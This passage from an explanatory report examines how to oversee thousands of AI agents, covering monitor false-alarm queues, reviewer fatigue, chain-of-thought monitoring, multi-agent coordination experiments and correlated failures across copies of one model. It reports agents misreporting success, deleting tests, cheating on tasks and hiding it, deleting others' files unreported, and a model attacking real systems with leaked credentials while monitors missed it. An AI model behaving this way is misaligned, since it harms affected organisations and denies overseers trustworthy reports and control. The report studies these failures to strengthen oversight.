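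Responsibility is also clearer with one supervisor. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a "many hands problem" in the European Union's AI Act. The Act divides duties among the company that makes a model, the company that builds a system on it and the organization that uses the system, and agents make it harder for each to find out what the others know. National authorities and the EU's AI Office also divide enforcement between them. An organization can't change this by appointing one supervisor, but its staff and outside investigators will at least know whom to ask.

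A single supervisor can compare agents and notice, for example, that two of them are overspending a shared budget. Other patterns involve so many agents that no local monitor would notice them.

### From 200,000 actions to 1,018 flags

Suppose an organization runs 10,000 agents, about as many as OpenAI had working at once on the equations of fluid motion. Each agent takes 20 consequential actions an hour, such as changing a file or sending a payment. If people spent a minute reviewing each action, the organization would need more than 3,300 reviewers working at any time. So it uses a monitor, a program that examines every action and flags those that look wrong, and people review only the flagged actions.

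| | Per hour |
|---|---|
| Consequential actions | 200,000 |
| Harmful actions, at 1 in 10,000 | 20 |
| Harmful actions flagged, at 90% | 18 |
| Harmless actions flagged, at 0.5% | 1,000 |
| All flags | 1,018 |

Only about one flag in 57 is real, even though the monitor correctly clears 99.5% of harmless actions, because harmless actions far outnumber harmful ones. Seventeen people who each review 60 flags an hour can handle 1,020 an hour, and the flags would keep them busy about 99.8% of the time. Keeping all 17 seats filled day and night would take more than 70 people working 40 hours a week. Doubling the number of agents would double the number of flags.

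False alarms account for nearly all of this work. A monitor that caught 99% of harmful actions instead of 90% would add only two flags an hour. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.5% to 0.1% would reduce the flags to about 218 an hour, which four people could handle.

With a given monitor, though, fewer false alarms usually mean more missed cases. In Turan's test, an AI model scored the risk of each action from 0 to 100, and actions above a threshold went to a person. Catching every dangerous action required a threshold so low that almost every safe action was flagged too. Turan chose mostly difficult cases, so a monitor should do better on ordinary work. The 90% and 0.5% in the example are assumptions and may be optimistic for difficult cases.

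### Why waiting times climb

Seventeen reviewers are not enough, even though they can review two more flags an hour than the average of 1,018 that arrive, because the number of arrivals varies. If flags arrive independently of one another, the hourly total typically differs from the average by about 32, and it exceeds what the team can handle in almost half of all hours.

Quiet hours don't fully make up for busy ones. Suppose the team can review 1,020 flags an hour, and 1,050 arrive in one hour and 990 in the next. The team carries 30 flags over from the first hour and clears them in the second. If the quiet hour comes first, the reviewers run out of work but can't save the spare time for later, so 30 flags are still waiting at the end of the second hour.

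For a single reviewer, a standard queueing model with random arrivals and random review times gives

average wait = u / (1 − u) × average review time

where u is utilization. If a review takes a minute on average, the wait is 1 minute at 50% utilization, 9 minutes at 90% and 99 minutes at 99%. The denominator is the share of time the reviewer has to spare, so when that share shrinks to a tenth, the wait grows about tenfold.

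For a team with one shared queue, the formula becomes

average wait = chance that all reviewers are busy / (reviews possible per hour − flags per hour)

With 17 reviewers the chance is 99% and the spare capacity is 2.1 reviews an hour, so the average wait is 0.99/2.1 hours, or 28 minutes. One more reviewer makes a very large difference:

| Reviewers | Utilization | Average wait | Time to clear 300 extra flags |
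|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 99.8% | 28 minutes | 6 days |
| 18 | 94% | 43 seconds | 4.8 hours |
| 19 | 89% | 16 seconds | 2.5 hours |
| 20 | 85% | 8 seconds | 1.6 hours |

The 28-minute wait is a long-run average that takes weeks of continuous work to reach. If the team started with an empty queue, the wait would be about five minutes after eight hours, so a manager who tested the arrangement for one day could easily conclude that 17 people were enough.

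The last column shows what happens if a faulty software update causes 300 extra flags at once. A new flag then waits about 18 minutes behind them, and the 17-person team needs six days of round-the-clock work to get back to normal. Such bursts are likely because agents that run the same software can make the same mistake at the same time. The average waits in the table are calculated for flags that arrive independently, so real waits would probably be longer.

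A long queue matters most if agents keep working while their flags await review. At 20 actions an hour, an agent takes about nine more actions in 28 minutes. The supervisor could instead pause each agent until someone has reviewed its flag. That would also shorten the queue, since a paused agent raises no new flags, but false alarms would interrupt 1,000 harmless pieces of work an hour.

Sorting the queue would help more than speeding it up. If the 17 reviewers could always take the 18 real cases first, those cases would wait less than four seconds on average. To do this, reviewers would need to know which flags are urgent. An Anthropic engineer quoted in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) complained that agents are not good at signalling this, and show "the same level of concern" whether the problem is comparable to an unopened juice box or a bleeding finger.

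The queueing model favours a central team in one respect. If 18 reviewers each had their own share of the agents and a separate queue, the average wait would be 16 minutes instead of 43 seconds, because one reviewer could be idle while flags piled up for another. The difficulty therefore comes from sending too many cases to the centre rather than from pooling the reviewers.

### What constant review does to people

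The calculation treats reviewers as machines that work at a steady speed and never make mistakes. Real attention is scarcer than that.

Anthropic's study of its own workforce shows how quickly agents can exhaust human attention. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. They call human attention the bottleneck for what agents produce. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. The share of employees' interactive sessions devoted to "meta-work", or managing agents instead of doing the task itself, rose from 10% to 22%.

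Hochstein notes that, at 250 words a minute, an employee in marketing and communications would need 12 hours just to read what the agents wrote in a week. It would take 26 hours in legal and policy work, 43 in finance, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week.

Most of this burden is coordination: employees answer agents' questions, write specifications for them and set up one agent to review another's work. The figures therefore show that attention is scarce, but not that harmful actions got through. Hochstein also points out that the study doesn't discuss whether idle agents matter to the business. One harmful action that nobody reviewed could do much more damage than a few idle agents.

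*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) provides more direct evidence on oversight. It reviews research on "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying close attention to what they are approving. The workload in the example would encourage this, because each reviewer would see about one real case an hour, and someone who approved everything without looking would be right 98% of the time.

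*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes approval of individual actions as "already showing strain". It reports that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability.

Skill can decline as well as attention. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an "irony of automation" that the more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get and the less they know about what it is doing. Yet they have to take over in the rare cases the system can't handle, which tend to be the hardest. Mitchell and colleagues see the same thing happening with AI agents, and sum it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". For example, experienced programmers who supervise coding agents may treat an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it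 passes its tests.

They also describe how the damage could spread to the agents. Developers often train models on people's approvals. If tired reviewers approve whatever is easy to skim, training can reward confident, oversimplified summaries, which make the next review even less careful.

Mitchell and colleagues ran no new experiments, and much of the research they cite is about people using AI for their own work, not professionals reviewing a stream of flags. They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine only returns results to evaluate, while an agent acts, so its supervisor has to follow a multi-step plan as it unfolds. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but we can't infer from it how fast a trained reviewer's judgement declines.

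Turan simulated what would happen if a reviewer's accuracy declined quickly. Each simulated reviewer made no mistakes in the first 10, 25 or 50 cases. After that, the reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action fell by 2 percentage points with every case until it reached 20%. Turan then varied how many of the 125 actions went to the reviewer.

| Cases before the reviewer tires | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if everything is sent |
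|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending everything was worse in all three cases, because routine actions used up the attention needed for dangerous ones. The percentages let through are high because the actions were hard to judge. No people took part, and Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which has no recovery. The simulation shows that extra review can reduce safety, but finding the point where this begins would require testing real reviewers.

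If the same curve applied to the team of 17, even the reviewer who lasts 50 cases would be down to 20% after an hour and a half at 60 reviews an hour. The team would then stop fewer than 4 of the 20 harmful actions an hour, though its utilization would still be 99.8%.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers take enforced breaks, rotate between tasks, and regularly do the underlying work without AI to keep up their skills. Reviewers could also record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. Managers could plant known errors among the cases to test whether reviewers still catch them, and watch for reviews that get faster while the approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues warn that tracking reviewers' speed and approval rates is a form of workplace surveillance, and people may start to change how they work to score well on the measure.

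Most of these remedies take up reviewing time. A ten-minute break every hour would reduce each person's capacity from 60 reviews to 50, so the organization would need 21 reviewers instead of 17. Planting one error per reviewer per hour would bring the total to 1,035 cases, which is more than 17 people can handle even without breaks. Reviewing related actions together could save some time, because the reviewer would have to understand the task only once.

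Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, lists allocating attention as the central concern in overseeing agents, whereas conventional software is organized around commands. Turan similarly treats oversight as allocating a limited resource. On this view, a supervisor should judge each extra flag by whether it is worth the attention it takes from other flags.

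### Letting AI monitors do more of the work

The usual remedy for overloaded reviewers is to have AI do more of the checking. Suppose a second AI model examines the 1,018 flags before people see them. It clears 90% of the false alarms but wrongly clears 10% of the real cases. About 116 flags an hour remain, which three people can review at 65% utilization. However, about 4 of the 20 harmful actions now get past the monitors instead of 2.

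This works only if the second model is good at recognizing the first one's mistakes. If both are versions of the same model, they may be wrong about the same actions, which would be a common-cause failure. Using a stronger model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. When Turan replaced the model that scored the actions with a stronger one, the results improved only slightly.

AI companies, outside organizations and governments already use AI monitors to track AI systems during training, testing and deployment, according to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. How well these monitors work depends partly on what they can read. Some see only an agent's actions, while others also read its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they act.

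*Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, found that monitors that could read an agent's chain of thought did better than those that saw only its actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. It describes leading models as "generally—but not perfectly—monitorable". A monitor doesn't have to be as capable as the agent it watches. The paper also found that a weak monitor watches a strong agent better when given more computing time, especially if it can read the agent's reasoning. Asking the agent follow-up questions also improved monitoring.

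These gains require more computing power. One option in the paper is to replace a model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer and is about as capable. The smaller model is easier to monitor but more expensive to run. An organization with 10,000 agents would pay the extra cost for each one, although the total might still be much less than the cost of hiring people to read the output.

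Agents' reasoning may not remain readable. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), written by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, among others, calls monitoring this reasoning promising but imperfect, and says every known method of oversight misses some misbehaviour. The *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, warns that technical and commercial pressures could end the ability to monitor models this way. Even a safety measure could contribute, since training a model on the quality of its reasoning steps might make it safer in some ways but make its reasoning less reliable as evidence.

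Experts disagree about how serious the threat is. Those consulted for *Loss of oversight* were divided on whether models will eventually do most of their reasoning in internal numbers that people can't read. Many thought developers could train models to be easier to oversee, though most methods for doing this are at an early stage.

An AI system can also act as the supervisor. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how Anthropic had Claude run a small vending machine, which lost money. Anthropic repeated the experiment with better models and better oversight tools, including a second AI agent as "CEO", and the business did much better in the company's own offices. Because Anthropic changed several things at once, the improvement can't be credited to the CEO agent alone. The same system later lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5 at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, which shows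 that supervision that seems to work in one place can fail in another.

Outsiders have had little information about how well such arrangements work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish measurements of how well they oversee their agents' actions, and says that outside evaluators will check Anthropic's measurements.

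The number of flags is a poor measure of how well the monitor works, so a separate measure of quality is necessary. Suppose the monitor in the example stopped recognizing harmful actions but kept raising false alarms. The total would fall from 1,018 flags an hour to about 1,000, which is less than the ordinary variation from one hour to the next. In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators could at least have noticed that their alarms had gone silent, but these reviewers would be almost as busy as before. Because one monitor watches every agent, all 20 harmful actions an hour would get through, wherever in the organization they occurred. The organization could detect the failure by regularly planting known harmful actions in the stream that the monitor examines and checking whether it flags them.

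## Do teams of AI agents work better with a central coordinator?

The supervisor in the last example checks what agents do but doesn't divide up their work. Several experiments have directly tested whether a team needs a coordinator to do that. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared five arrangements. Suppose the task is to assess a planned merger between two companies.

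- A single agent reads the news, the official filings and the market data in turn.
- Independent agents each work on the question separately, and a program joins their answers together without comparing them.
- In a centralized team, a coordinating agent gives each worker part of the question, checks the results and combines them. Workers communicate only with the coordinator.
- In a decentralized team, the agents are peers who debate the question with one another for several rounds to reach a consensus.
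- A hybrid team has a coordinator but also lets workers exchange some messages directly.

Kim and colleagues gave every arrangement the same tools, instructions and computing budget. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) and eight of the models on two more, which makes 260 configurations. The average success rates on five of the benchmarks were:

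| Task | Single agent | Independent agents | Coordinator | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% | 61% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% | 35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% | 66% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | 44% | 51% | 49% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% | 33% |

On the sixth, which involved typing commands to run a computer system, independent agents succeeded 35% of the time, a single agent 34% and a coordinated team 28%. The hybrid was the best of the teams at fixing bugs and at crafting, but a single agent did better on both.

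Teams helped most in financial analysis, where agents can study revenue, costs and the market at the same time. Crafting in Minecraft, however, has to happen in sequence. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed six blocks and crafted the wall. A coordinated team assigned one agent to the recipe, a second to the inventory and a third to the crafting, although only the third job was necessary.

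Success depended much more on the task than on whether a team had a coordinator. Teams of peers did better than coordinated teams on three of the five tasks in the table. In the paper's overall averages, peers succeeded 47.7% of the time, coordinated teams 46.3%, and single agents 46.6%. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, especially in bug fixing, where each configuration was tested on only 20 problems.

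The finding that held up best in the paper's statistical checks is that teams stop helping once a single agent can solve about 45% of the tasks. The study's models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now more than a year old, so newer agents probably exceed that rate on many more kinds of tasks. But the study gave teams no more computing power than a single agent, and an organization that wants a result quickly may be willing to pay for more.

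### Two kinds of error amplification

Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, teams of peers by 7.8, and coordinated teams by 4.4. Single agents failed 53.4% of the time, so even a team that failed every task would have less than twice as many failures. The 17.2 figure therefore cannot mean 17 times as many wrong answers.

The current version of the paper separates two measures. The task-level one compares results:

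task-level amplification = team's failure rate / single agent's failure rate

The paper puts it at about 1.1 to 1.3. Its overall averages give 63/53.4, or 1.18, for independent agents and 1.01 for coordinated teams. The trace-level figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the text that agents produce as they work. They aren't evidence that a coordinator prevents three-quarters of wrong answers. After allowing for other features of the teams, Kim and colleagues found no clear link between trace-level amplification and success.

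Their breakdown of errors is better evidence that checking helps. Single agents left out information established earlier at a rate of 16% to 25%, compared with 24% for independent agents, 11% for peers and 8% for coordinated teams. So peers who checked one another's work achieved most of the improvement that coordinated teams did. Misunderstandings between agents were most common in hybrid teams, at 12%, compared with 3% for peers and 2% for coordinated teams.

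### Assigning work in advance

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) measured how fast teams of one to five agents wrote a mathematics library, analysed data or drew a picture in code. Each project had 20 subtasks. In the most parallel version, 18 of them were independent, and in the most serial version, 16 depended on one another.

Amdahl's law, a standard result about computers working in parallel, gives the best possible speed-up:

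speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that can run in parallel and s is the number of agents. With five agents, the limit is 3.6 if p is 0.9 but only 1.2 if p is 0.2.

The median speed-up was 1.36 when the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance, but 0.88 when the agents divided the work themselves, which means the typical team in that second group was slower than one agent. A job that takes one agent an hour would take 44 minutes with subtasks assigned in advance and 68 minutes when the agents divided the work. The same pattern appeared with all three models tested.

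The self-organized teams lost time when two agents edited the same file at once and one silently overwrote the other's changes. Agents also rewrote teammates' finished files, or started on a function before the code it depended on existed. Compared with teams whose work was assigned, the self-organized teams had more failed tests (a median of 19, against 4), sent more messages, and had more rounds in which agents used computing power but completed nothing.

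Teams without fixed assignments did have one advantage, because a faster agent could take over a slow one's unfinished subtasks. The slowest agent typically held up the average teammate by 1.4 seconds per round, compared with 2.6 seconds when assignments were fixed.

Mieczkowski and colleagues call the teams with assigned work centralized, but no coordinator directed them during the project. Assigning the work this way was more like writing a fixed-time signal plan when the engineer knows exactly what tomorrow's traffic will be. The researchers had specified every dependency beforehand, and the work did not change. A live coordinator would often have to discover the dependencies during the project, so its advantage might be smaller.

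### Building software with hundreds of agents

In early 2026, the software company Cursor tried to build a web browser with hundreds of agents. Lin writes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the first version of the system gave all agents equal status. Each agent checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, locked the file so no other agent could change it, and claimed a task. Agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and 20 of them got about as much done as two or three. Removing the locks helped a little, but agents still chose small, safe changes, and none took on the hard problems.

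Cursor then separated the roles. Planners created tasks, workers carried them out without talking to one another, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. The agents wrote more than a million lines of code in about a week.

Too much central control also failed. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes one version in which a single lead agent planned, assigned tasks, reviewed code and merged the results. It sometimes stopped its workers, did their work itself or announced that the project was finished when it wasn't. Another version sent all code through an "integrator" for quality control, which became a bottleneck for hundreds of workers. In the final design, a main planner hands parts of the project to subplanners, which are fully responsible for them. Each worker uses its own copy of the code and reports to the planner that requested the task. This is close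 to layered control, although the upper layers are also AI agents.

Cursor changed models and instructions as well as structure, so Lin's account is not a controlled comparison. An experiment at Anthropic also shows that agents with locks and equal status can succeed. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents with no coordinator wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. The project took two weeks and cost just under $20,000, and the compiler could build the Linux operating system.

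One difference is that Carlini's agents locked single tasks, not a file that everyone needed. If two agents claimed the same task, the software that stored the code made the second choose another. Carlini also spent most of the effort on tests that showed agents what still needed fixing. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. But when the agents turned to compiling Linux, which was one giant task, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. The team had no coordinator, but Carlini solved the problem from outside it by reorganizing the work. An existing compiler handled most of the files in each trial, so different agents found bugs in different files.

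A hierarchy doesn't remove the problem either. By mid-2026, Cursor's planners sometimes independently designed the same component, which Cursor calls "split-brain design". The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* describes a test in which an old and a new version of the system each rebuilt a database program from its 835-page manual. In the new version, planners recorded decisions in shared documents and a neutral agent settled conflicting edits. With one of the models, the old version accumulated more than 70,000 conflicts in two hours and the new one fewer than 1,000.

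### Results that favour less central control

*Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) treats central and decentralized teams as the ends of a scale, depending on how many decisions the designer leaves to agents further down. Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, found that a point between the ends worked best. In a pilot with eight agents, an AI judge scored the quality of their solutions from 0.25 to 1:

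| Arrangement | Information each agent receives | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order, self-chosen roles | The finished work of all earlier agents | 0.72 |
| Coordinator | A role assigned by the coordinator | 0.64 |
| Announced intentions | The roles that others plan to take | 0.51 |
| Full autonomy | Roles from previous tasks | 0.50 |

With 16 agents and stronger models, working in a fixed order still outperformed using a coordinator by 12% to 14%. Agents could see what was missing and add it, or decide not to contribute. Announced intentions were less useful because agents could change their plans, much as Surtrac's forecasts for the next intersection become inaccurate when a signal changes its schedule.

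Working one at a time is slow, however. If each agent takes a minute, 16 agents need 16 minutes, while a coordinator can plan for one minute and have the other agents all work during the next. The best arrangement also depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did 3.5% better when agents chose their own roles, but GLM-5, an open model, did almost 10% worse. All the tasks were artificial and no person graded the answers, so the ranking may not hold for real work.

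Agents can sometimes coordinate with almost no negotiation. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026), copies of one model exchanged rankings of their goals once and then decided separately who should get a disputed goal. Across 8,511 disputes, copies of five of the seven models tested agreed on the first attempt more than 90% of the time. That may not be enough for a long project, because with a 90% chance of agreement in each dispute, the agents would agree on the first attempt in all of ten independent disputes only 35% of the time.

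Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, removed even the exchange of rankings and told each agent only that the others were running the same model. Performance fell substantially in team games with four or more interchangeable agents. Identical agents with identical information have no obvious way to decide which of them should do what, whereas each traffic signal has its own location and queues.

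### Why the results differ from those for traffic

Self-organizing traffic signals reduced delays, but self-organizing coding agents got in one another's way. These results conflict less than they seem to. None of the street trials compared locally controlled signals with a central computer that adapted to traffic, and in Kim and colleagues' study, agents working as peers did about as well as coordinated teams. Only the failures of the coding teams that had to divide up shared work still need explaining.

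Lack of ownership explains the self-organized teams' trouble better than dependencies between subtasks do. Dependencies did stop Carlini's agents when one bug blocked everyone, but in Mieczkowski and colleagues' experiment, the gap between assigned and self-organized work was most striking in the projects with the fewest dependencies. In a city, each signal has its own intersection, and no other signal can change its lights. The self-organized coding agents had to settle who would do what, and any of them could overwrite a file. In this respect, the teams with assigned work resemble decentralized signals more than the self-organized teams do, because each agent worked separately on its own part of the work.

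The small size of Kim and colleagues' teams explains less of their results. Most teams had no more than four agents, with some tests of up to nine, so a coordinator was unlikely to be overloaded. The tests could therefore have missed a weakness of central control, since Cursor's integrator did become a bottleneck with hundreds of workers. But Cursor's equal agents were already failing with 20, so adding more agents is not enough to make self-organization work.

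A team that communicates in words uses many tokens (words or pieces of words) on messages, whether or not it has a coordinator. Kim and colleagues allowed an average of 4,800 tokens per attempt. A single agent took about 7 turns, so it had some 670 tokens per turn. Coordinated teams and teams of peers both took 26 to 28 turns, so they had fewer than 190 tokens per turn. This helps to explain why teams often did worse than single agents, but not why a coordinator would do better than peers. However, the number of connections does rise faster among peers as a team grows. If 100 agents all talk to each other, they form 4,950 pairs, while a coordinator with 99 workers has only 99 connections. Traffic signals avoid this growth by exchanging messages only with their neighbours, which few of the agent teams were designed to do.

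How well the local rules are refined probably matters a great deal. Gershenson's first traffic rule also broke down in heavy traffic until it had a minimum green time and limits on platoon size. Telling agents to share a file and coordinate among themselves is cruder than that. In *Waggle*, Zou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a local rule instead of writing one. The rule determines what each agent does, what it passes on and when it revises a conclusion, and old messages expire. In one test, each agent had a private piece of the information needed for a task and could contact only a few neighbours. With 64 agents, the trained rule succeeded 58% of the time, compared with about 15% for fixed rules and simple message exchange. The test compared only local methods, so a well-designed coordinator might still do better.

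The best-supported explanations are therefore that no agent was responsible for some of the work and that the rules for settling conflicts were crude. To tell these apart, researchers could give each agent a fixed part of a project, refine the rules, and compare the team with one run by an equally refined coordinator while the requirements keep changing. Changing the requirements matters because most of these experiments kept the task fixed, which favours planning in advance.

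### Finishing the job and catching misconduct

All these experiments test how well agents coordinate, but none tests how well anyone oversees them. Carlini's compiler could build a version of Linux that starts on ordinary PCs, but for one step it used the existing compiler it was supposed to replace. Carlini writes that Claude "simply cheats here". Cursor's agents similarly used ready-made components in a browser they were supposed to write from scratch, though Lin attributes this to incomplete instructions. A score based only on whether the software ran would not have reflected either problem.

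Cursor also got more done by tolerating a small, steady rate of errors, because other agents soon fixed them and a final pass could remove the rest. That is reasonable for a typo in code that nobody uses yet, but if an agent sends a customer's money to the wrong account, another agent may not be able to reverse it.

Many deployed agents also don't work on a shared product. Suppose 500 companies each use 20 agents to answer customers. The 10,000 agents have no common code where a conflict could reveal a problem, and no final test that they all have to pass. If one agent in each company starts to promise refunds that it isn't allowed to give, each company may treat it as an isolated mistake. Only someone who can compare reports from many companies would notice the pattern. These agents can do their work without a central coordinator, but overseeing them requires some way to combine information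 from different companies.

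## Where does the comparison with traffic break down?

### Evidence that agents write themselves

A detector in the road registers a car physically, and a generator measures the grid's frequency directly. But much of the evidence about AI agents is text the agents wrote, such as summaries of finished work, answers to questions and chains of thought. This text can be wrong in ways that hide what a supervisor needs to find.

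*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found that coding agents severely misreported their success in about 2% of 8,600 real sessions. One agent that could not convert a test to a new format deleted the test and declared the conversion complete. Asking the agent afterwards may not reveal the misreporting. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

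In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which people install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

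Throughout the incident, the model wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Researchers later showed the outputs it had received from other computers, one at a time, to separate copies of the same model. The copies judged that 79% of these outputs probably came from real systems, whereas the model had clearly labelled only about 1% that way during the incident. In July, Anthropic said that the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

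Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after it has acted. They missed the Mythos 5 incident because they concluded from the same reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

Software outside the agent can record payments, deleted files and network connections, which gives supervisors stronger evidence than text. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection of cases in which agents overstepped their instructions or deceived users, found none in which an agent had effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence. Routine monitoring could therefore have caught them all. The collection predates the incidents of July 2026, so it can't show whether this is still true.

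Even an accurate record of actions needs more interpretation than a traffic count. A controller can use a count of 12 cars without further information, but a log entry showing that an agent deleted 12 records may be evidence of routine maintenance or serious damage, depending on what the agent had permission to do. In another of the four incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the attack was allowed because the company had the same name as the exercise's fictional target.

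### Many copies of one model

The cars on a street have different drivers, so their mistakes rarely coincide. But 10,000 agents may all run on one model, so many of them could make the same mistake at once. The monitors that check them may run on that model too, and could miss the mistake for the same reason.

Suppose five checks examine every harmful action, and each misses 10%. If they fail independently, all five miss the same action only 0.1⁵ of the time, or once in 100,000 cases. Now suppose that a fifth of each check's misses have one shared cause, such as a trick that none of the five recognizes. Reliability engineers call this share the beta factor. In 2% of cases the shared cause is present and every check fails. In the other 98%, the checks fail independently, each about 8.2% of the time. With n checks,

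share of cases that all checks miss = 0.02 + 0.98 × (0.08/0.98)ⁿ

| Number of checks | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.65% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.00% |

In the earlier example, 10,000 agents took 20 harmful actions an hour. Five independent checks would let one through about every seven months. With the shared cause, they would let through almost ten a day. The last three checks add very little, and adding more could not bring the share of harmful actions that get through below 2%. Halving the shared part would bring it down to about 1%.

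Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how far AI models' errors coincide. Their formula for two checks with miss rates p₁ and p₂ is

joint misses = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the errors. If both checks miss 10%, this is 1% + 9% × ρ, so the 2.65% in the table corresponds to a correlation of 0.18. When 15 openly available models judged whether statements were true, the correlation between their answers' errors was about 0.25, which would give 3.25%. The assumption that a fifth of misses are shared is therefore not extreme, although judging short statements is much simpler than judging an agent's work.

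Shared errors are also hard to notice, because the checks agree. In some of the comparisons by Gorbett and colleagues, up to 37% of the statements that both models accepted were false. They looked for contradictions, such as two models both accepting that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. This method finds some shared errors without needing the right answer, but it misses errors when both models consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one.

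The evidence that buying models from different companies reduces shared errors is weak. Gorbett and colleagues used two methods to read models' judgements from their internal activity. With one method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other method, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so choosing accurate checkers matters more than choosing different brands. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), which studied agents in financial markets, found that two highly capable models from different companies made more similar errors than two weaker models from the same company. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that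 counting providers can overstate how diverse a group of models is.

Voting has the same problem. A standard formula treats n voters with pairwise correlation ρ as equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent voters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between agents running on the same model and 0.40 between agents running on different ones. Ten agents are then equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters if they run on the same model and 2.2 if they run on different ones. Even a million copies of one model would be equivalent to fewer than 1.5. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a similar result for software written by AI models, in which a majority vote among five versions improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

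The highest correlations, 0.74 to 0.82, come from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. Part of that correlation may come from the questions rather than from any similarity between the models, because even careful and independent forecasters are wrong in the same direction when an event surprises everyone.

Using many copies of one model also has an advantage for oversight. A test of one copy provides evidence about all the others, and a developer can correct a fault in every copy. A city can't test one driver to find out how the rest will behave, or replace them all with better ones.

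How often agents cheat can depend heavily on the model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, gives the share of test runs in which agents cheated to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives much higher rates for Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%). In one example from Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

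If an organization gave one such task to each of 10,000 agents, at these rates about 80 would cheat with the best model and 6,280 with the worst. Rates in everyday work are probably lower, because researchers choose scenarios that offer a chance to cheat. The averages also don't show whether different models cheat in the same scenarios, which someone combining models would need to know.

Testing also cannot rule out a fault that every copy shares. Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal how severe the behaviour in the four incidents could be. The company had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real.

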